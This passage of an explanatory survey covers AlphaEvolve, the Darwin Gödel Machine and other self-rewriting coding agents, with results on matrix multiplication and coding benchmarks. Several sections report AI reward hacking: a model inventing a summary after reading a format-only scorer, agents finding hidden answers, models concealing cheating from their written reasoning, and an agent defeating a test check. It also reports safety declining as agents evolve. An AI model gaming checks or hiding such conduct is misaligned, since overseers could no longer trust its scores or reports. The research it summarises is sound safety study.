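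Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies, a family of methods that can certainly exploit loopholes. Lehman and colleagues describe how a University of Freiburg team applied a simple version to the Atari game *Q\*bert* and it found an unknown bug that raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. If Qiu and colleagues are right, their method protects only against loopholes that small changes would break. It would not rule out a tall pole that falls over, because the pole would still fall if its dimensions were slightly different.

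Language models also differ from evolved candidates in that they can read about their own evaluation. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise several articles, one of which was missing. It opened the scoring program, found that the program checked only the format, and made up a summary. Sims's creatures could not inspect their fitness function, so only repeated selection could reveal what it rewarded. Language models sometimes need experience to discover a way to cheat, too. When agents played the word game Wordle with the solution hidden somewhere they could access, they often played several games before finding it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that they cheated much more often after finding it.

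Developers can tell a language model not to cheat and check its written reasoning for signs that it has, but neither safeguard is reliable. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), reinforcement learning on coding tasks led all four models tested to cheat. Forbidding cheating delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it, and the models often hid or disguised it in their written reasoning. Cheating can also raise scores in evolutionary systems that use language models, such as AlphaEvolve, and in agents that rewrite their own code, where selection still keeps whatever scores best.

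## AlphaEvolve: evolution with language models

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is an evolutionary algorithm that uses large language models to vary programs. Thompson's program flipped bits at random and Koza's swapped random branches, whereas AlphaEvolve's language models read earlier programs and their scores, then write changes to the code as a programmer might. Evaluators still score every new program, and selection favours the better ones.

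### One pass through the loop

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain how a run works. The user supplies a program that runs, however badly, and adds comments to mark the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes an evaluator, usually a Python function that runs the program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier programs, along with several others as inspiration.
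2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, together with the user's instructions and any useful equations or papers.
3. A language model answers with edits. Each edit quotes some lines of the parent and gives the lines that should replace them.
4. AlphaEvolve makes the replacements, and the evaluator runs and scores the new program.
5. The new program joins the database with its scores.

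In one illustration, the parent is a program that recognises images with 86.2% accuracy. The language model detects that the program's neural network has only three blocks of layers, and substitutes six lines of code for the three that create those blocks.

AlphaEvolve used two of Google's Gemini models, a faster one that produced many suggestions and a more capable one that produced fewer but better ones. Testing a single program can take around 100 hours of computing, so the evaluator can start with easy tests and drop the programs that fail them.

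The database helps prevent the loss of variety that stalled Hillis's early runs. It draws on two older methods. One keeps the best program of each kind, even if other kinds score higher, and the other lets separate populations evolve side by side. Novikov and colleagues also found that scoring programs on several measures often helps even when the user cares about only one. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to work differently, which gives the language models more varied examples.

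### What the language models add

Google DeepMind had already combined evolution with a language model in FunSearch, which it published in 2023. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) credits FunSearch with record-breaking cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line, and with better rules for packing items into bins. AlphaEvolve works on a larger scale:

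| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to test a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
| Suggestions needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Language models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | The best available |
| Scores | One | One or several |

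Random mutation usually breaks ordinary code. Koza's trees avoided this, but people had to design the trees' instructions and the rules for changing them. A language model needs no such rules, and it can change several places in a file consistently. In the matrix experiment described below, AlphaEvolve added a penalty to one part of a program and a setting for the penalty's strength to another. Neither change would have been useful alone, and random mutation would rarely make both together.

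Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve's components by removing them one at a time. In one version, the language model always started from the original program, so nothing evolved. Others left out the background information in the prompt, used only a small language model, or allowed changes to one function instead of the whole file. Another left out the prompt instructions that AlphaEvolve normally evolves. Every removal gave worse results on matrix multiplication. On a second problem, about packing spheres, they removed only evolution and the background information, and each removal again gave worse results.

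Each result averages three runs per target, so small differences between the versions may be due to chance. The tests show that evolution improves on what a language model can do by itself, but they don't measure how much a language model improves on older kinds of mutation, because none of the versions replaced the model with random mutation.

### Strassen's seven multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is about multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. To multiply two matrices, we combine each row of the first with each column of the second. If the first matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the second has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the top left entry of the product is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. Each of the product's four entries takes two multiplications, so this method takes eight in total.

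In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. If the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h), his products are:

| Product | In the example |
|---|---|
| p₁ = a(f − h) | 1 × (−2) = −2 |
| p₂ = (a + b)h | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| p₃ = (c + d)e | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| p₄ = (b − d)(g + h) | (−2) × 15 = −30 |
| p₅ = (a + d)(e + h) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
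| p₆ = d(g − e) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| p₇ = (c − a)(e + f) | 2 × 11 = 22 |

Additions and subtractions then give the four entries:

- top left: p₅ + p₄ − p₂ + p₆ = 19
- top right: p₂ + p₁ = 22
- bottom left: p₆ + p₃ = 43
- bottom right: p₅ + p₇ + p₁ − p₃ = 50

Strassen's method uses one fewer multiplication than the standard method but more additions. This is faster when the entries are themselves large matrices, which take far longer to multiply than to add. A 4 by 4 matrix, for instance, can be split into four 2 by 2 blocks. Strassen's method then multiplies two such matrices with seven block products, each of which takes seven ordinary multiplications, for a total of 49 instead of 64.

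The same trick works on larger matrices, which we can split repeatedly, so using even one fewer multiplication in the 4 by 4 case saves a larger percentage as the matrices grow. For 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, we can split each side into quarters six times, and a method that uses 48 multiplications in the 4 by 4 case would need about 12% fewer in total than Strassen's.

### How AlphaEvolve found 48

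An algorithm with 48 products amounts to a list of 2,304 coefficients. For each product, 16 coefficients combine the entries of the first matrix, 16 combine those of the second, and 16 determine how the product contributes to the answer. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a standard program that searches for coefficients by a gradient method, and AlphaEvolve evolved this program instead of evolving the coefficients directly.

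The evaluator ran each version of the program from several random starting points. It scored the version on the fewest products it reached for each matrix size and on how often it reached that number. It also rounded every coefficient to the nearest whole or half number, so a list that was only approximately right didn't count.

The successful program resulted from 15 mutations. Some of the new code adds random noise to the search or overwrites coefficients at random, which can free the search from a dead end. Other new code penalizes coefficients far from whole or half numbers. The penalty starts at zero and grows during the search.

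A computer can check the result completely. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) gives the equations that the coefficients of any such algorithm must satisfy. For 4 by 4 matrices there are 4,096 equations, and an algorithm that satisfies them all is correct for every pair of matrices. The 65,536 test strings for Hillis's 16-input networks also allow a complete check.

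According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve tried 54 matrix sizes, matched the record for 38, beat it for 14 and fell short on two. The largest improvements removed three multiplications, such as from 66 to 63 for a 3 by 4 matrix times a 4 by 7 matrix.

### The conditions on the record

Novikov and colleagues present the 48-multiplication algorithm as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting in 56 years. The setting matters because people and machines had already found algorithms with fewer than 49 multiplications for special cases. In 2022 AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system, found one that uses 47, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

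*Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019) describes another method, which by its formula needs only 46 multiplications. An older method that divides by 2 also needs 46. Both require that x times y equals y times x, which holds for numbers but not for matrices. Neither method can therefore multiply larger matrices block by block, so the saving doesn't carry over to them.

AlphaEvolve's algorithm works on blocks, but its coefficients are complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. A complex multiplication takes at least three real ones, so the original version saves nothing on matrices of real numbers. In June 2025, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic removed this limitation in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* by finding a change of coordinates that turns all the coefficients into ordinary fractions.

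AlphaEvolve may not have been the first to reach 48 multiplications, even with complex numbers. Moran and colleagues credit Kaporin with a 2024 algorithm that uses complex numbers and 48 multiplications. They proved that no change of coordinates of this kind can turn Kaporin's algorithm into one that uses only real numbers, so AlphaEvolve's was more useful.

The record was still 48 multiplications in the University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, a catalogue entry stored in November 2026. *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026) gives 34 as a lower bound on the true minimum. Epoch AI, in *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, poses 47 as an open challenge and thinks 48 is probably not the best possible. People have also improved the algorithm in other ways. For example, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more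 accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, give a version in which rounding errors grow more slowly with the size of the matrices.

AlphaEvolve had a smaller part in another matrix result. Mathematicians measure the speed of a multiplication method by an exponent, with the number of operations for n by n matrices growing roughly as n raised to that power. The exponent is about 2.81 for Strassen's method and 2.79 for the 48-multiplication one. Theoretical methods reach about 2.37, but they are faster only for astronomically large matrices. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the best known exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. About 60% of the gain came from a search program they designed themselves, and the rest came after AlphaEvolve improved the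 program.

Two months later, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) reached 2.37115924. Zadeh built on the formulation of Dupont and colleagues but adapted established optimisation tools to the problem by hand. An expert could therefore still improve on AlphaEvolve's search program for this problem.

### Gains in Google's computers and elsewhere

Google used an early version of AlphaEvolve to assign jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that runs out of processors while it still has free memory can't take another job, so the memory goes to waste. AlphaEvolve evolved a formula that scores each available machine:

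score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes. On a machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, both shares are 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free, c is 0.5 and m is 0.1, so the score is −5.8. The job goes to the first machine, which still has free processors and memory in the same proportion, whereas the second would have had 72 gigabytes left but only 2 processors.

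The formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, which Novikov and colleagues confirmed with measurements after deployment. They preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers can read it, debug it and predict what it will do. They also had it rank only machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job, so a bad formula could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine that can't run it.

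The last two terms are easy to explain, since their sum is smallest when the two shares are equal. The first two terms of this one-line formula are easy to read but harder to explain, because they favour machines with plenty of room, while a common rule for packing bins does the opposite and uses the fullest bin that can hold the item.

AlphaEvolve also rewrote an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips by removing unnecessary bits. Chip designers confirmed that the new version was correct, and other design tools found the same improvement independently. A year later, in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called a circuit AlphaEvolve proposed for the next generation of chips "counterintuitive yet efficient". If Dean meant the same circuit, engineers could still understand it.

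The following gains come from Novikov and colleagues for 2025 and from Google DeepMind for 2026:

| Year | What AlphaEvolve worked on | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Matrix code for training Gemini | 23% faster, cutting total training time by 1% |
| 2025 | Code for attention, a core operation in language models | 32% faster |
| 2026 | Google's Spanner database | 20% less extra writing to storage |
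| 2026 | Model that corrects DNA sequencing errors | 30% fewer errors in detecting variants |
| 2026 | Model for running power grids | Finds workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14% |
| 2026 | Circuits for a quantum computer | A tenth of the previous error |
| 2026 | Delivery routes for the company FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient, saving over 15,000 km a year |

For the attention code, the evaluator compared each version's output with the original's on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. Google chose which successes to publish, so the table can't show how often AlphaEvolve fails to improve on existing code.

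### The trial on 67 mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one, one more than the previous record. Many of the existing records are probably optimal, so a match may be the best possible result.

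*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial, on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The team included the mathematician Terence Tao, as well as Adam Zsolt Wagner, who had helped to build AlphaEvolve. The system matched the best known results in most cases, improved on several and fell short in others. The team reported failures as well as successes, even for problems they had tried only briefly, so the trial is better evidence of AlphaEvolve's reliability than Koza's list is of genetic programming's. However, the problems suited the method, because most of them involve finding an object that makes some number as large or as small as possible, and an evaluator can compute that number.

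Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours. As with the matrices, AlphaEvolve mostly evolved programs that search for the object. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow answer from a language model could therefore provide a program that searched through millions of candidates.

More capable language models were not always the better choice. On one problem about functions, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but its calls cost so much less that it beat the published record for a few dollars. Some runs that used only the best models did worse than runs that mixed in weaker ones, perhaps because the weaker models added variety. On a harder problem, however, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

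AlphaEvolve did best when the score rewarded small improvements. In one problem, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. Counting the touching cylinders would give no credit for near misses, so the team scored the distances between them instead, and the search succeeded sooner. Thompson had needed a similarly sensitive evaluator for his tone circuit.

Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve is good at finding results already within reach of current mathematics, where nobody had spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

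They also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", another case of specification gaming. Some evaluators tested a condition, such as a function never being negative, only at separate points, so a function could pass while dipping below zero between them. Urania's designs had exploited the same kind of gap when they were tested at too few frequencies. Other loopholes came from evaluators that relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models. Mathematicians can often check a final object exactly and reject a false record, but exploiting the loophole may already have used up the search time.

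### A construction that people explained

One of the 67 problems asks for the smallest Kakeya set, a set of points that contains a complete straight line in every direction. In the version that Georgiev and colleagues used, each coordinate is a whole number from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime, and lines that leave one side re-enter on the other. For p = 5 in three dimensions, there are 125 points and 31 directions, and AlphaEvolve's set has 53 points.

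They wanted a rule that works for infinitely many primes, so they had AlphaEvolve write a program that builds a set for any prime, and scored it on many large ones. One of the resulting rules, for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, gives sets of this size:

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

Mathematicians already had a construction with the same first two terms, so the improvement is small. Testing can't cover every prime, but Deep Think, an AI system that writes proofs, derived formulas for the sizes of such sets and proved them.

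In four dimensions, the team had to check Deep Think's proof by hand. The proof connected the size of AlphaEvolve's set with elliptic curves, which explained an odd-looking term in the formula. The mathematicians also compared the set with a published one and found that the two matched everywhere outside a three-dimensional slice and were similar inside it. The team had not given AlphaEvolve that publication, though its language models may have been trained on it.

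Understanding a construction also helped people improve one. For the related problem of Nikodym sets, in which every point of the space lies on a line whose other points belong to the set, AlphaEvolve proposed a set built from complicated surfaces, which Deep Think struggled to analyse. The mathematicians replaced the surfaces with simpler ones, added ideas from probability, and found a better set than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous best published one.

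### An algorithm that nobody has fully explained

People understand the 48-multiplication algorithm less well. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic removed the complex numbers from it and found that its products fall into a group of 16 and a group of 32. A set of 32 symmetries turns any product into all the others in its group, so one product from each group is enough to rebuild the whole algorithm. But they write that the "structural origins remain unclear" for symmetries like these. Nobody has explained why 48 products are enough, or shown whether 47 would be.

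The algorithm has no close relatives with the same number of products, so researchers can't compare it with them for possible clues. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (2026) proves that any essentially different 48-product algorithm must differ from it in at least four products. Mathematicians know much more about Strassen's seven products, since every algorithm that multiplies 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications is Strassen's in different coordinates.

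The search program that found the 48 products is easier to read because the language models added comments explaining their changes, but the comments can mislead. One line that cuts the coefficients to a fifth of their usual size has two comments above it, the first about starting with smaller coefficients and the second about increasing them slightly. The second comment probably dates from a later mutation that raised an even smaller figure. The comments also give only the intended purpose of a change. To find out which changes the search needed, someone would have to remove them one by one, as Thompson did with the cells of his circuit.

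### What people still decide

The user chooses the problem, marks the code that AlphaEvolve may change and writes the evaluator, and people decide whether to use the result. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it. In one experiment, they asked for small Nikodym sets on a grid of q by q points, where q is the square of a prime. AlphaEvolve's sets left out only about q log q points. They then ran it again with the hint that a set could leave out about q<sup>3/2</sup> points, which is far more when q is large, and it found several ways to do so.

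Users can let language models make some of their decisions. A model can grade a program for qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as simplicity, and it can write some of the instructions in the prompts. AlphaEvolve also speeds up the training of the Gemini models it relies on. So far this feedback is weak, since it shortened training by 1%, and Google's engineers decided to use the faster code.

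On 9 July 2026 Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers, after a private preview that began in December 2025. In *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, Beyer (2026) promises them "human-readable" code. Customers can read the code to check for anything their evaluator didn't test, but they have to know what to look for. Even Georgiev and colleagues wrote some evaluators with loopholes, so ordinary customers probably will too.

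## The Darwin Gödel Machine: agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve improves other programs, but people write and maintain AlphaEvolve itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes an evolutionary system whose candidates edit their own code. Each candidate is a coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and change files until it has finished a programming task. An agent's own code is also a set of files, so the agent can edit it like any other code. If the changes make the agent better at programming, it may also make better changes next time.

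### Proof before every change

The name refers to an older, theoretical design that Schmidhuber (2003) describes in *Gödel Machines*. The design is a program with two parts. One part works on the task people have set. The other searches for a new version of the whole program, together with a proof that switching to it now would bring more reward on average than keeping the present version. The machine switches once it finds such a proof. The new version can replace any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs. Schmidhuber named the machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

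The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the rewards and whatever people know about the environment. They must also account for later opportunities to improve. Suppose the machine finds a change that would double its speed, but by searching a little longer it could find one that triples it. Keeping the present version includes continuing the search, so the machine can prove that it should switch now only if waiting is worse. Schmidhuber concluded that it would never get stuck on a minor improvement the way Hillis's early runs did.

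Gödel also showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine would therefore have to ignore some useful changes. This did not worry Schmidhuber, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But engineers constantly adopt unproven changes after trying them out.

Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody can prove an extra testing tool will help a coding agent, because the effect depends on the language model's training and on the task. Their system instead tests each new version of the agent on programming problems. This makes self-rewriting agents practical but gives up Schmidhuber's guarantee that each change will help. A good score is evidence only about similar problems, and the search can get stuck. To reduce the risk of getting stuck, they borrowed from Darwinian evolution and kept many versions instead of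 one.

### The archive and the loop

A run begins with a single agent that has two tools. One runs commands, and the other views files or overwrites them, always as a whole. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement.
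3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
4. An evaluator gives the child 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well enough.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The language model inside the agents stays the same while the code around it evolves, including its instructions, its tools and the order in which it does things.

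The chance that an agent becomes a parent is proportional to this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(a − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here a is the share of tasks the agent solved, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. Once it has nine working children, its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only a fifth of the tasks. The formula favours agents that solve many tasks and have not already been used often as parents.

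The search keeps weaker agents available because later ones may build on them. Two ancestors of the best agent in the main run scored lower than their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded both. Zhang and colleagues call this search open-ended, although its goal, a higher test score, is fixed.

### What the agents gained

Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on two sets of tasks. SWE-bench Verified contains real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, each producing one new agent, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14% to 38% on a sample of Polyglot. On the full Polyglot set, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

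Engineers can easily follow the changes behind these gains. One agent gave itself a command that replaces a passage of text in a file, provided the passage occurs exactly once, so it no longer had to rewrite the whole file. Many later agents descended from it. Other agents added ways to view selected lines, to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best, or to take earlier failed attempts into account. Human designers of coding agents use similar features. A language model proposed each change in words before an agent wrote it, whereas evolution on Thompson's chip exploited physical effects that he could not identify.

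To find out which parts of the method mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran versions without them:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |

The archive was essential, because without it one bad change harmed everything that came after. Self-modification mattered less. The system still achieved about 60% of the gain on both benchmarks when the starting agent made all the changes and the improved agents played no part in improving the next ones.

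The comparison also somewhat favours the full system, because its SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about 22,000 dollars, while the run without self-modification and the run without an archive cost about 10,000 dollars each. Such runs are expensive to repeat, but Zhang and colleagues did run the full system three times on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

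They then put other language models into the starting agent and the best evolved agent:

| Evolved and tested on | New language model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements carry over to other models. They clearly do on SWE-bench, but on Polyglot the gain almost disappeared when the model was changed. The Polyglot agents had evolved with o3-mini solving the test problems. Replacing it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the starting agent's score from 14.2% to 32.0%, slightly above the score that 80 rounds of evolution had reached with o3-mini.

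The Polyglot result also casts doubt on the assumption that an agent that scores better will be better at modifying itself. The agents used o3-mini to take the Polyglot tests but Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change their code. With Claude, the evolved agent was barely better at the Polyglot exercises than the starting agent. It did somewhat better than the starting agent on SWE-bench (24.5% against 20%), which resembles self-modification more closely because both involve editing large Python projects.

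The best evolved agent on SWE-bench did about as well as the best human-designed open-source agent whose score the benchmark's organisers had confirmed. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) gives 49% for the leading agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model the evolved agents used. By April 2026 the leading score was 78.4%, with a newer model.

### What people kept fixed

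The agents could edit their own Python code, but people controlled nearly everything else. People chose the language model, the benchmarks, the rule for picking parents and the instructions that o1 followed when it proposed improvements. The agents ran in a sandbox, which keeps a program from affecting the rest of the computer, with time limits and restricted internet access. This is a breeder scenario because people controlled which agents reproduced, but researchers disagree about whether such systems bring AI closer to evolution outside human control.

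In a separate experiment, one agent earned a perfect score by defeating a check instead of fixing the fault the check was meant to detect. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the researchers noticed because the archive records every change to the code.

### A better way to choose parents

Later researchers have replaced some of these fixed parts or let agents edit them. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, questioned the rule for choosing parents. They measured how well an agent's own score predicts the best score among its descendants. In runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was only 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, so an agent with a mediocre score can still have excellent descendants.

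Their system scores an agent by the combined pass rate of the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 4 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 18 of 30, while agent B passes 6 of 10 and its descendants pass 12 of 30. B does better on its own, but A is more likely to become a parent because its combined pass rate is 22 of 40, or 55%, compared with 18 of 40, or 45%, for B. After Wang and colleagues removed the tests that would have made the comparison circular, the correlation between this measure and the descendants' best score was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot.

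The system also doesn't have to give every new agent a full set of tests. After each test it can continue with the same agent, test another or create a new one, so an agent that fails nine tasks in a row need not use up more computing time. Wang and colleagues compared it with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with SICA, another agent that edits its own code. All three had the same starting agent, the same language models and a limit of 800 tests:

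| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | stopped by errors | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The saving in time is large, but the lead on SWE-bench amounts to two tasks out of 60. A longer run on all 500 tasks, which raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%, is more convincing. Wang and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on a related benchmark, leaving out every task that had appeared in the run. It solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human design running on the same language model. Wang and colleagues describe this as human-level design of coding agents. But *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) found that when existing coding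 agents were asked to develop new agents, the results rarely matched human designs.

Other successors change how agents learn from one another. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), groups of agents share their experience, so a good agent can help to repair a faulty one. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent can study how an agent from another line of descent handled the same task. This brings back something like crossover, which the original system lacked. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a score of 78.3% for the Mendel Gödel Machine on the 60 SWE-bench tasks. That system used a newer language model, so the difference from earlier scores doesn't measure the value of the method.

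A long evolutionary run may not be necessary. The agent in *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) writes new tools for itself while it works on a task. On the same 60 tasks, it beat the best of three earlier self-evolving agents by five tasks (8.3 percentage points). Each of those agents needed more than 500 hours of evolution beforehand.

### Agents that edit how they improve

The Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions for proposing improvements were about coding, and the agents could not change them. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part does the task and a second part can edit both the first part and itself. At the start, the second part's only instruction is to change any part of the code.

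The researchers tried hyperagents on tasks where being good at the task does not necessarily make an agent better at modifying itself. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Another was to write a reward function, the equivalent of a fitness function, for training a simulated four-legged robot.

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
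| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0% | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people | 59% | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 71% | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents whose modifying part stays as it was at the start | 0% | 0.213 |

The first row overstates the progress on papers, because the starting agent failed only because its answers were in the wrong format. Hyperagents clearly outperformed the unchanged system, but their lead over the version people had adapted could be due to chance. They did at least as well as that version without anyone having to adapt them. On coding, they did no better than the original system, scoring 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark.

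The last row suggests that changes to the modifying part mattered, and a further experiment tested this directly. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on papers and robots, fixed their modifying part so it could no longer change, and gave them a new job, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. In 50 rounds, the evolved modifying part produced agents that graded 63% of the solutions correctly. The modifying part from the starting agent typically produced no agents that could grade any solutions. Moving only the evolved modifying part to the new job worked almost as well as moving the whole hyperagent.

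This is better evidence than the original system provided that the ability to improve can itself improve. But the advantage shrank over time. When the researchers let the modifying part evolve again and ran 200 rounds, hyperagents with previous experience reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, a difference that chance could explain. The experience gave them a head start, but it may not have raised the level they could eventually reach.

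The hyperagents had also written code to track their scores and keep notes. In one note, a hyperagent wrote that version 55 judged papers most accurately but was too harsh, and suggested combining version 55's critical reasoning with version 64's better balance. Such notes help people follow a run, but the notes could be as misleading as the comments in AlphaEvolve's programs.

People still fixed the language model, the tasks, the evaluator and the number of rounds, partly to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation. The main experiments also kept a fixed rule for choosing parents, but in preliminary experiments hyperagents could edit that rule too. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), Dream-RSI instead improves the way it explores while the coding agent stays the same. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes a safeguard in AIDE², which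 keeps a change to itself only after the new version passes an evaluation that it can't see.

Neither hyperagents nor the Huxley-Gödel Machine could retrain their language models. Zhang and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that agents might eventually rewrite the code that trains the model. That would let agents change far more of what determines their behaviour, and people would find the changes much harder to read than a new editing command.

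### Whether safety survives

Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful behaviour in the agents from their 2025 experiments. But the main runs selected agents only for their coding performance, so selection would not have preserved a safety property that coding didn't need. Thompson's circuit lost an ordinary chip's tolerance of heat and cold for the same reason.

A safety property may even lower an agent's score. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites evidence that training a model to be safe can make it worse at reasoning. Selection for reasoning would then favour agents that had lost some of the effects of that training. The survey also describes a tipping point at which many small losses add up to a collapse.

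Experiments on other self-evolving agents have found such losses. *SEABench* (2026) compared agents before and after they evolved. In 720 tests, the evolved agents completed 47.2% of the tasks and the original agents 35.7%. In a larger set of 3,435 attempts by each group, the evolved agents had 1,105 safety failures (32%) and the original agents 833 (24%). The cases came from a search for situations in which evolution causes trouble, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they do show that an agent can become more capable and less safe at the same time.

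Safety can decline even when agents learn only from harmless tasks. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) studied agents that store what they learn from such tasks in a memory, and tested every 20 steps how often an attacker could get them to misbehave. Attacks soon succeeded much more often, and the success rate stayed high. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining.

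*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found a similar effect in models trained on data they had generated, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Further safety training only partly reversed the effect. The study hypothesises that the agents relied too much on past experience without questioning it. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), the study found that safety can decline through changes to the model, the memory, the tools or the workflow.

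The Darwin Gödel Machine's language model is frozen, but its agents rewrite their tools and workflow, and hyperagents added a memory of their own. Results from other kinds of agent don't show how much safety these systems would lose. To find out, researchers would have to run the same safety tests on the starting agent and its descendants.

Zhang and colleagues propose making safety part of the score, and perhaps adding a component that can halt the rest of the system and that agents can't modify. Agents could game a safety score like any other, so people would still need to inspect the changes. The original SWE-bench run produced about six agents a day, few enough for people to read every change. *Hyperagents* warns that more capable systems could change faster than people can audit them.

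## Systems that choose their own problems

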